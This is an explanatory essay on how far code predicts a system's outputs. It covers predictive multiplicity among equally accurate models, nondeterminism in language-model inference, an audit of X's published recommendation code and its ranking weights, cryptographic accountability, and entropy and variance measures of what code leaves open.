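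Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a model learning the wrong lesson from its training data. One program for diagnosing skin lesions from pictures relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would probably use the ink, so someone who studied the pictures could foresee the fault. When the training process is underspecified, the same pictures can produce models with different faults, and studying the pictures won't reveal which fault a particular model has.

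D'Amour and colleagues looked for this by training models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then giving them stress tests. Some tests used altered inputs, such as noisy images, while others compared accuracy between groups of people or changed one detail of an input to see whether the output changed. The team tested systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. In every area they found models that did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on the stress tests.

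They also argue that developers can often demand better behaviour without losing accuracy. For the spam filter, adding a few harmless emails containing only "free" to the training data would be enough, since training would then push a towards 0 and b towards 1.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of how much the choice among similar models matters. Predictive multiplicity is their name for the situation in which models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting answers about the same case. They start with the most accurate model as a baseline and count another model as a competitor if its error rate is higher by no more than a chosen tolerance. Then

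ambiguity = share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline
discrepancy = largest share of cases on which any single competitor disagrees with the baseline

Their example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. Each of the four combinations occurs 25 times, and the right answer is yes if a case has exactly one of the features. The model outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ t. No choice of weights gets all four combinations right, but four models get three of them right. The table gives one possible set of weights for each.

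| Model | w₁, w₂, t | Neither | Only x₂ | Only x₁ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | −1, 1, 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 1, −1, 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1 | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four models are 75 per cent accurate, and each is wrong about a different group of 25 cases. With model 1 as the baseline, every competitor gives a different result on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity is 100 per cent, because in every case at least one competitor gives a different result from model 1.

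Marx and colleagues also proved a limit on discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × the baseline's error rate + tolerance

When two models that answer yes or no disagree on a case, one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the sum of their errors, which in the example is 25 + 25 = 50. If the baseline is accurate, any single competitor can disagree with it on only a small share of cases. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different competitors can be wrong about different cases.

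They then analysed records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among models at most 1 per cent less accurate than the best one, the discrepancy was over 17 per cent. The ambiguity was 44 per cent, meaning that the predictions for 44 per cent of the people in the data depended on which of these models the developers picked.

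*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the same data using small decision trees instead of weighted sums. An exhaustive search found more than two million trees of comparable accuracy, with an ambiguity of about 52 per cent. Training only 500 models in the ordinary way revealed an ambiguity of about 48 per cent, so developers don't need an exhaustive search to find most of the affected people.

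Ambiguity can overstate the problem, because it counts a person as affected even if only one tree among two million gives a different result from the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also calculate each person's conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side. If 490 of 500 models approve a loan and 10 reject it, the ratio is 0.02. If 260 approve and 240 reject, it is 0.48, and the team recommends that a human help decide such cases.

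They also found that the choice of training examples can matter more than the seed. In one experiment, they generated data in which half of the cases were unpredictable because yes and no were equally common among them. Ten thousand trees trained on a single sample, with varying seeds and settings, still mostly agreed about these cases. A set of just 200 trees, each trained on a different random selection from that sample, came much closer to showing the true amount of conflict. However, the team defined comparable accuracy generously, accepting any tree within 10 percentage points of the best one, which was right about 78 per cent of the time.

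### Fifty models from the same code and data

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, 50 for each combination of image type and network design. Within each combination, they kept the code, training images and settings fixed and changed only the random starting weights of the network's last layer. In the formula, they varied s and held E, h, T and P constant.

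The effect depended heavily on the task. With one network design, at least two of the 50 models disagreed with each other on only 1.2 per cent of blood-cell images. With another design, this happened on 50 per cent of breast ultrasounds. Training more models could raise these percentages but not lower them, because an image counts as soon as any two models disagree on it.

The models were equally good as far as the test images could show. A statistical test found only two that were clearly less accurate than the best in their group. But in one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16 per cent, and the test still couldn't separate the models. Some may have been worse, and a larger set of test images might have revealed this. That would make the choice less arbitrary in principle, but it doesn't help a hospital that has only the smaller set.

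The models usually disagreed less when accuracy rose. Replacing a network of 5.3 million weights with one of 19.5 million raised the average accuracy on breast ultrasounds from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays the larger network was no more accurate, and agreement hardly changed. On some images all 50 models were wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

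Forecasts of quantities can differ even more often than yes-or-no answers. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compares forecasting models whose accuracy is close to the best. It counts two forecasts as disagreeing if they differ by more than half of the best model's typical error. This threshold is low, since two models that are typically wrong by 10 units can easily be more than 5 units apart. On most datasets, at least two of the models disagreed for almost every forecast, and a single pair disagreed on close to half of the forecasts on average.

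### One prompt, a thousand times

After training, the weights stay fixed, and operators can remove randomness from the choice of tokens by setting the temperature to zero. Even then, rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently when the batch size changes.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows how sensitive a computed sum is to the order of addition. Four numbers and their negatives should add up to exactly zero, but adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

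Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got an identical result every time. It found that differing answers to the same request aren't caused by the processor adding the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation. An inference server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice gives the same answers both times.

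Batch size matters because it affects how the software divides the additions among processor cores. When there are many requests, each core can add up a whole column of numbers for one of them. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds their partial sums, which changes the order of the additions.

The company gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and stopped each answer after 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

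Both are correct, so this first difference is harmless, but the consequences can be more serious in models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a small early rounding difference can lead such a model into a different chain of reasoning and change its accuracy.

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order however many requests there are. To sum 1,000 numbers, the software ordinarily splits them into however many pieces will keep the processor busy, for example four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the split is always three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whether the server is busy or idle. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

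The fix makes the server slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the company improved one part of it. The company had not tried hard to optimise the rest. Outputs may still change if the operator switches to another processor or software version.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. One widely used step in training language models lets processor cores add their results in whatever order they finish, and a common way of avoiding this needs 40 per cent more arithmetic. Training again with the same code, examples, settings and seed may therefore still produce slightly different weights.

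### What engineers record instead of code

A programmer can often delete one hand-written rule without changing the others, but learned weights depend on each other. If both weights of the spam filter start at zero, they each end at 0.5, and an email that contains only "free" scores 0.5 and gets through. If the maintainers then remove the input "prize" and retrain the filter, the weight for "free" rises to 1 because it has to account for all the spam by itself. The filter now blocks every email containing "free", although nobody decided to treat that word differently.

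In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google called this entanglement and summed it up in the principle that changing anything changes everything. Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, and the effect varies a great deal. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to the larger network, agreement among the 50 models changed for 3.9 per cent of the blood-cell images and 66 per cent of the breast ultrasounds. But a maintainer can't tell from the code which images will change.

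Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, concludes that a code repository can no longer serve as the sole record of how a system behaves. Engineers also have to keep snapshots of the data, the definitions of the inputs computed from the data, the weights and the prompts, along with a history of which version of each produced which model. Alenezi's formal definition adds the computing environment. To reproduce an old output, engineers need the matching versions of all of these, as well as the request and any random seed used in answering it.

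Alenezi contrasts this with traditional development, which assumes that source code fully determines behaviour. That assumption already failed for programs with look-up tables or rankings, and machine learning made the problem much larger. Alenezi draws on earlier literature rather than new measurements, and acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from reviews, interviews and reports by single organisations.

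Requirements also change, and for a learned system they are typically a set of test cases and a threshold chosen by the team, such as an error rate below 1 per cent. The team can test only a sample, so it may approve a system that misses the threshold by luck. Alenezi calls a release test sound at level δ if the probability of approving such a system is at most δ. Suppose the team picks 299 cases at random and approves the system only if it gets all of them right. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent passes with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent.

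This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the average over cases like those in the test. Both spam filters would pass a test on emails like the training emails, although they disagree about the friend's message. The guarantee can also stop holding if the emails people send change over time.

### Is a learned model still software?

Some people argue that a learned model is a different kind of thing from software, mainly because people make and repair it differently. A programmer decides what a program should do and writes its instructions, and if it goes wrong, someone can find and rewrite the faulty one. Nobody chose the 235 billion numbers in Qwen3-235B, and developers who dislike its answers usually train it further or reword its prompts. On this view, a model runs on software the way a video meeting does. The meeting can go badly while the software works perfectly, and nobody would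 look for the reason in the code.

Others reply that a computer running a model is executing code on data, as it always does. Ordinary programs also use random numbers, contain numbers that nobody chose by hand and fail in ways their authors didn't expect. Lenders have relied on statistical credit scores since the 1950s. A developer could even write all the model's weights into the program as constants, making them part of the source code.

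A middle position compares the change to the earlier one from hardware to software. Physically, a program is just a pattern of electrical states in a machine, but someone who knew only this would have had little idea of what programmers could do.

The formula y = P(x, D, c, w, r) fits the view that learned systems lie at the far end of a range, since they need no new term in it and there are many cases in between. The shop's postcode table holds 1,000 numbers that people typed in, the spam filter has two weights that a program computed, and PageRank computes a score for every page on the web. Moving the weights from w to P by writing them into the code changes no output, and neither does moving a threshold into a settings file.

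But the formula does not measure how much a person can learn by reading each part. Someone who has all the weights of Qwen3-235B still can't work out its answers. The model uses about 22 billion weights for each token, which means roughly 44 billion multiplications and additions. At one per second, she would need about 1,400 years to compute the first token.

Large models are hard to read because they have so many weights and the weights are so entangled. A single weight rarely has a meaning of its own that a reader could look up. A price table with a million postcodes is still readable, because she can look up one postcode and see its factor, which the other rows don't affect. The spam filter's two weights were learned, yet they are as easy to read as a thermostat's thresholds. The people who see a difference in kind are right that finding and rewriting the faulty line no longer works for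 large models, but this would be equally true if a person had typed in all the weights.

Ordinary code written around a model can keep some of the program's properties predictable. For example, a price cap, which the two booksellers' programs lacked, would limit the price no matter what a model proposed. Reading the code also helps somewhat when a model supplies one input to an otherwise readable program, as the language model Grok does when it labels posts for X's feed.

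## What did X's published recommendation code let outsiders predict?

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). On 31 March 2023, the day of the first release, X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". We can test this claim by asking what a reader of the code could predict about someone's For You feed, the posts X shows by default when a person opens the app.

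### Two repositories

X has published its recommendation code in two repositories (public folders that record every change to the code), which contain different programs. The older one, twitter/the-algorithm, dates from March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), University of St. Gallen researchers who audited it, count only two substantial updates since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second added 65,319 lines in a single step and connected the feed to Grok, X's language model. Musk said in 2023 that X changes its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, so the public copy was probably out of date for most of this time.

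The newer repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, is a rewrite that X released on 20 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) quotes Musk promising to repeat the release every four weeks. According to Paul, in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*, the new repository initially had just under 10,000 lines, compared with about 615,000 in the older one. The new code is shorter partly because a model replaces many hand-written rules.

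At the top of the repository, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) lists seven additions made in an update on 15 May 2026: a program that finds and ranks posts from start to finish, a small trained model to run it with, a service that classifies posts and detects spam, a system for placing advertisements, more information about viewers, more information about posts, and new sources of posts. The ranking weights, which determine how much each type of reaction counts, followed on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

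### How the feed works

The programs in both repositories build a feed in roughly the same steps:

```
posts = candidates for this viewer
drop posts that are too old, duplicated or already seen
for each remaining post:
    predict how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it ...
    score = sum of (weight × probability) over all these reactions
    multiply score by adjustment factors
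drop posts with labels such as spam or gore
sort by score, then mix in advertisements and other items
```

The 2025 version has about 1,700 candidate posts. X states in the older repository that about half of the posts come from a search of the accounts the viewer follows. The rest come from accounts that the program predicts will interest her.

X's recommendation system uses two kinds of weights. The learned weights, w, are inside the model that predicts reactions. The ranking weights are a few dozen settings, one for each type of reaction. People at X choose them, so they belong to the configuration, c.

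A reader who has the steps above and the 1,700 candidates, but neither kind of weight, can predict very little about the order. Specifying the first ten posts takes up to 107 bits, about twice as many as specifying the five headlines on the news page. Outsiders also lack the list of candidates.

### What was missing in 2023

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the first release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. X had published code for training its ranking models but neither the models nor the training data, since these would have exposed users' private behaviour. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the ranking to find out why a post had appeared in someone's feed. X suggested training the models on simulated data, from which engineers could learn how to build such a system but not what X's users react to. Narayanan considers the data much more important than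 the code, because models trained on the same data by different methods usually behave more alike than models trained on different data by the same method.

The ranking weights weren't in the code either. X stores them separately because it adjusts them often, so it had to publish them in an additional file. By the time Narayanan wrote, X had already changed that file once. X was similarly criticized in an analysis for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics for releasing the code without the key settings, the model's inputs or its learned weights.

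The code showed that X multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times as many readers. Suppose the rule raises a post's score from 0.10 to 0.20. If 300 other candidates score between 0.10 and 0.20, the post overtakes all of them, but if none do, its rank doesn't change. Any extra readers also react to the post, and their reactions affect later rankings. Only X could measure the effect, by switching the rule off for some users.

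The published weights supported a few useful predictions. For instance, negative feedback counted heavily, so people could expect to improve their own feeds by telling X which posts didn't interest them. Narayanan also pointed out that the formula left out how long someone pauses at a post, but the 2025 code contains five weights for this.

### Tracing the code backwards

The 615,000 lines of code are too many to read sensibly from beginning to end, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They used language models to help find definitions, then checked every claim about the code themselves. They counted a component only if the code that builds the feed can reach it. They followed each such component's inputs until these ended inside the repository or led to something X had not published. They call the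 second case a dead-end and found 13.

They also sorted the components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect.

| Class | What a reader can see | Example | Dead-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The age limit for posts | 0 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X runs it with | The ranking weights | 3 |
| III, interface only | A request to another program, but not how that program works | The model that predicts reactions | 6 |
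| IV, opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

The paper follows one post through the program to show how the classes work in practice. The post is a reply by a subscriber with a blue checkmark, whom the viewer doesn't follow.

About 35 sources can supply posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and settings outside the code determine which of them run. The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, and it can't be a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen. These rules are Class I. Next, the program gets information from other services, such as the author's checkmark and a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests. It sends this information to a model, which returns 15 probabilities, and then multiplies each probability by its ranking weight and adds the results. The model is Class III and the ranking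 weights are Class II.

The program then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. Finally, X can switch on four filters that remove posts Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

The most exact thing a reader can learn about this reply is that two default factors of 0.75 multiply its score by 0.5625. Even that is uncertain, because X can replace both defaults while the program is running. If the reply's score starts at 0.20, an invented figure because the code gives no way of calculating the real one, the defaults reduce it to 0.1125. That puts it below an ordinary post that scores 0.15 and comes from an account the viewer follows. If X has set both factors to 1, the reply stays ahead of that post.

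The ranking weights are an extreme case of the same problem. All 30 have a default value of 0.0 in the code. Someone who ran the program with these defaults would get a score of zero for every post, so the scores couldn't be used to rank them. The web page *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes the definition of the weight for replies that the author responds to, and explains that the zero is only a placeholder. X can set this weight anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000, so a reader can't even tell whether such a conversation helps or harms a post.

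### Code that no longer runs

Old code in the repository can mislead readers. When X updated the feed, it left old code in place, including three complete 2023 versions of the program that assembles the feed. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references in these files to settings that the 2025 code doesn't define. The references look broken, but the feed never reaches them, and the July 2023 version defines all 36 settings.

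The 2025 repository still contains a rule that exempted verified authors by default from a limit on reaching strangers. Other authors' posts could normally reach a stranger only if someone that person followed had liked the post or followed its author. The published program no longer uses this rule, though a reader who found it could easily conclude that the exemption still existed. The multipliers of 2 and 4 for subscribers are also gone. The checkmark is now an input to the prediction model, which may raise or lower a post's score because of it. The size of that effect can't be read from the code, because it depends on learned weights that nobody outside X has.

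Bekavac and Mayer note that their check covers only the programs that X registered in the public code, which may differ from the ones on its servers. They can't say which switches are on, how often a rule applies or how much difference it makes to what people see. They also didn't examine the newer repository.

### What the code did settle

A reader of the 2025 code could still be sure of several properties, on the assumption that X was running it:

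- No post in the main ranking is more than 48 hours old. This doesn't extend to the video carousel in the feed, because X didn't publish the program that fills it.
- The main ranking leaves out duplicates and posts the viewer has already seen.
- Advertisements and other inserted items appear at fixed positions.
- X's reputation score for accounts, a version of PageRank that uses who follows whom, equals 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw score), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. A tenfold increase in the raw score therefore adds about 12 points, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them.
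- A high predicted chance that the viewer will report a post can't raise its score, since the allowed range for that weight ends at zero. X could get around this only with an override that the code also provides for.

These are invariants like those of the division program and the news page, and some are quite useful. The first rule, for example, fully explains why a friend's post from last week isn't in a person's main ranking. But the rules mostly exclude posts and do little to identify the ones that remain. The reputation formula is also limited because it isn't clear how much the prediction model uses the score.

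Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment next to the label's definition, the label doesn't affect recommendations. In the release, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, factor or model input that uses it. However, the program can record how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, and outsiders can't tell from the code whether some unpublished program reads those records.

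### Two weights and two posts

The ranking weights can determine the order of posts. Suppose the model predicts that the viewer will like post A with probability 0.12 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0 and 0.02, and all other reactions are ignored. A like has a weight of 0.5 in both the weights X published in 2023 and those of August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weight of a reply was 13.5 in the first set and 5.0 in the second.

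| Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.06 + 0.135 = 0.195 | 0.27 | B |
| 5.0 | 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 | 0.10 | A |

Both rows use the same code, posts, viewer and predictions. The order changes when the weight of a reply passes 6, where both posts score 0.12. A reader who knew everything except that weight could not tell which post comes first.

Even the published number may not be enough to predict the order. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists an extra 15 on the weight of a reply if it comes from a mutual follow. If the viewer and both authors follow each other, a reply has a weight of 20, and B is ahead again by 0.40 to 0.26. The order then depends on stored data about who follows whom, which the program has to look up.

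### What the August 2026 release added

The August release answered one of the questions that the audit of the older code had left open, namely which reactions X rewards. Antipov and Foreground Digital report the same values:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
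| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Many readers used the correct weights and formula but applied them to the number of likes and reports a post had received. Since 234 is 468 times 0.5, they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August X's developers added a comment explaining that the program multiplies the weights by predicted probabilities. According to the comment, the probability of a report is on average less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post, that adds 0.05 to the post's score, while a report with a thousandth of that probability subtracts about 0.023.

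X's engineers also designed the model in the newer repository to score each candidate post without access to the others. According to xAI, this means a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the same batch, although its position still does because the program ranks the candidates against each other.

Outsiders can now run the whole process, but without X's own learned weights. The trained model X released with the May update is a miniature version, and for the August code X supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations. Some settings also differ between groups of users in X's experiments. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still keeps secret the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules. X argues that spammers would otherwise use them to avoid detection.

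Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, finds the 2026 code less transparent than it first appears. He says that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts, while in the new one a Grok-based model controls the selection. If that model had learned a similar preference from its training data, the code would not show it.

X has also begun to give some users a little of the missing data through a tool called Under the Hood, which shows the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. The tool is in a pilot phase, open to a random selection of accounts at least a year old. A user whose posts have stopped reaching strangers may learn more from this list than from the code, because the filters in the code use these labels.

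### A mechanism in the sum

So far, the releases have done little to support Musk's claim. But there is a good case for publishing code that can't predict anyone's feed, because researchers can study its structure. Li and Gao examined one step in the 2023 version, the sum of weighted probabilities, and what it implies for posts that link to unreliable sources.

Because the score is a sum, any reaction can make up for the lack of another. With the 2023 weights, a post that the viewer will like with probability 0.54 and never reply to scores 0.27, the same as a post that she will reply to with probability 0.02 and never like. Li and Gao divide reactions into fast ones, such as likes and reposts, and slow ones, such as replies and quotes, which require writing. They call the ability of one kind to replace the other "engagement fungibility".

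In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, Li and Gao compared posts that had received the same total number of reactions. Replies made up 33.0 per cent of the reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4 per cent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. Posts linking to low-credibility sources therefore do better under a rule that lets likes substitute for replies than under one that requires some replies.

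Researchers rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, fitted a simulation of users to election posts and tested different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. A threshold worked much better, lowering a post's score if the model predicted too few slow reactions, however many likes it predicted. The result held in 46 robustness checks.

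This is consistent with the example of posts A and B, where changing one weight reversed the order, because a new weight can swap thousands of pairs of posts while the average difference between two large groups stays about the same. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about the effect of adding up reactions without knowing the weights, though they need the weights to predict a particular feed.

Li and Gao tested their own reconstruction on simulated users, without access to X's production records, so the real feed may behave differently. They also judged posts by the websites linked in them, not by whether the individual claims were true. X still combined reactions by adding them after it rewrote its code in 2026, so the mechanism remains worth testing on the real system. Without the published code, outsiders would have had to guess that X combines reactions this way.

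### Which code ran?

All of this assumes that X's servers run the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the running system. X also let outside researchers review the August code before its release, but reviewing the code can't show that X uses it.

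In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article about automated decisions in general, Joshua Kroll and six co-authors argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for holding a decision-maker to account. The code can be too hard to analyse, its behaviour depends on inputs and conditions that it doesn't contain, and outsiders can't confirm that the disclosed code is the code that ran. Cryptography can also make disclosure unnecessary by allowing an organisation to prove certain facts about a program while keeping the program secret.

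The basic tool is a commitment. X could put its code, settings and learned weights into one file, add a long random key, compute a short fingerprint of the result with a standard function, and publish only the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint, and X can't later find a different file that matches it. In a dispute, X gives the file and the key to an auditor, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

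A matching fingerprint proves that X hasn't altered the file since publishing the fingerprint, but X's servers could have been running something else. Kroll and his co-authors therefore combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince anyone that a committed program, applied to committed data, produced a particular output, without revealing the program or the data. In the report's notation, X would commit to P, D, c, w and r, then prove that y follows from them and the request.

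Such a proof takes far more computation than running the program, so X could hardly produce one for every feed. X could instead let an auditor re-run a random sample of past requests, which would take less computation. If code other than the published version produced 1 per cent of feeds and always changed the result, a sample of 299 would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, as with the release test for learned systems. The auditor would have to allow for posts with almost equal scores, which can swap places because of rounding.

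Commitments and proofs let outsiders check a program's past behaviour, but don't help them predict what it will do next. The August weights help with prediction only to the extent that people trust X to be using them.

### What researchers can request in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders another way to get the missing information. It has special rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Bekavac and Mayer describe the articles that matter for feeds. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language (Article 27) and assess and reduce the risks their design creates for society (Articles 34 and 35). Regulators can ask how a recommender works and why (Article 40(3)). Vetted researchers can get non-public data they need to study those risks (Article 40(4)). The Act doesn't mention source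 code, but nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it.

Article 38 requires platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. If that version is a chronological list of posts from followed accounts, anyone who can see those accounts can predict the list without reading any code.

For the standard feed, the audit lists specific things researchers can ask X for, including the values it actually uses for the ranking weights and switches, the prompts with which Grok labels posts, and Grok's error rate for each label. To find out whether the paid checkmark increases a post's reach, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score the same posts with and without the checkmark. Because this test uses the real learned weights, it would give a direct answer for the posts tested, which reading the code cannot do. Researchers could then compare the result with outside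 evidence, such as differences between the feeds of paired test accounts.

A platform can, however, object that a request for access would endanger its security or expose trade secrets, and the authorities then decide. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the Act, one concerning researchers' access to data.

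## How is the part that code leaves open measured?

Bekavac and Mayer's classes show which parts of X's program outsiders can't inspect, but not how much each part affects the feed. An unpublished table could determine the order of every feed or hardly affect any. Comparing the missing parts requires measuring how much each would reduce a reader's uncertainty about the output.

Counting the possible outputs, which gave 50 bits for the news page, is a crude measure because it treats likely and unlikely outputs alike. Entropy also accounts for how probable each output is.

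### Entropy

If a reader gives each possible output y the probability p(y), the entropy of the output is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) × log₂(1/p(y))

Eight equally likely outputs have an entropy of 3 bits, the same as the count gives. If the reader assigns one of them a probability of 93 per cent and the other seven 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.56 bits.

H(Y|P) is the entropy for someone who knows the program P. If she also learns the stored data D, her entropy falls on average by an amount called the mutual information, I(Y;D|P). The chain rule splits the whole gap into such steps:

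H(Y|P) = I(Y;D|P) + I(Y;c|P,D) + H(Y|P,D,c)

The first term on the right is the part that the data remove, the second is the further part that the configuration c removes, and the third is what remains after both. Learned weights would get their own term in the same way.

Consider a site that shows one of three articles at the top:

```
top = whichever of A, B and C has the most clicks
if promote = on and a coin toss gives heads: top = C
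show top
```

Suppose a reader knows that C has few clicks, and thinks that A and B are equally likely to lead and that the switch is equally likely to be on or off. C is at the top only if the switch is on and the coin gives heads, so the probability of this is 1/4. The table shows what happens if she learns first that A leads and then how the switch is set.

| What she knows | Probabilities | Entropy in bits | Reduction |
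|---|---|---|---|
| The code | A 3/8, B 3/8, C 1/4 | 1.56 | |
| The code and the clicks | A 3/4, C 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The code, the clicks and the switch | Off: A 1. On: A 1/2, C 1/2 | 0.50 on average | 0.31 |

The clicks account for 0.75 bits of the gap, the switch for 0.31 and the coin for the remaining 0.50. If the coin is a random number generator, knowing its seed would remove those 0.50 bits as well.

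The size of a step can depend on the order in which the reader learns things. Suppose a program shows whichever of two articles has more clicks, or the one with fewer if a switch called *reverse* is on. The reader thinks either article is equally likely to have more clicks, and the switch is equally likely to be on or off. Learning only the click counts or only the switch setting doesn't help her predict which article is shown, but she can work it out once she knows both. The chain rule therefore assigns the whole bit to whichever she learns second.

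The result also depends on the probabilities the reader assumes. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that A leads, and 90 per cent sure that nobody has switched on the promotion, gets 0.73 bits instead of 1.56 for the same three lines. Someone who is completely sure of both gets zero, even if she is wrong. Entropy measures a reader's uncertainty, so it is informative about the program only if her probabilities are realistic.

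Outsiders can check some of these probabilities by repeating a request within a few minutes, before the data and settings have had much time to change. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which search the web and then write an answer. The study used 200 questions that call for a list and sent each one to each service 50 times from each of two countries. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32 per cent of the time. A service that named A first in 80 per cent of its answers and B in the rest would produce this figure, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The entropy of its first item would be about 0.72 bits.

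This variation corresponds only roughly to the last term of the chain rule, because a provider may send requests to different servers or test different settings on different users, and the team couldn't separate these causes from chance. The number of repetitions also matters. Eight runs almost always revealed the most frequent first item if it led the next by at least 40 percentage points, but only about half the time if it led by 10 or less.

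### Shares of the variation

Entropy doesn't reflect how far apart outputs are, so two possible prices count the same whether they differ by a cent or a thousand dollars. For numerical outputs, engineers can instead use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Sobol indices give each factor's share of the variance.

Suppose a taxi app multiplies a rate by the number of people waiting and adds the result to the fare. The number waiting is stored data, and the rate is a setting. If the number is 0 or 20, the rate is 10 or 30 cents, and all four combinations are equally likely, the surcharges are:

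| | Rate $0.10 | Rate $0.30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 people waiting | $2 | $6 | $4 |
| Average | $1 | $3 | $2 |

The four surcharges differ from the mean of 2 by 2, 2, 0 and 4, so the variance is (4 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 6. The first-order index of a factor X is

S = variance of the average output for each value of X / total variance

The averages for the two numbers of people are 0 and 4, which have a variance of 4, so the data's index is 4/6. The averages for the two rates are 1 and 3, which have a variance of 1, so the setting's index is 1/6. The remaining 1/6 comes from an interaction, because the rate makes no difference when nobody is waiting. A factor's total index also includes its interactions, which gives 5/6 for the data and 2/6 for the setting. These add up to more than 1 because both include the same interaction.

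Feeds have interactions of this type too. In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out that a high weight for one type of content doesn't necessarily mean users will see a lot of it, since that also depends on how much of it other people produce.

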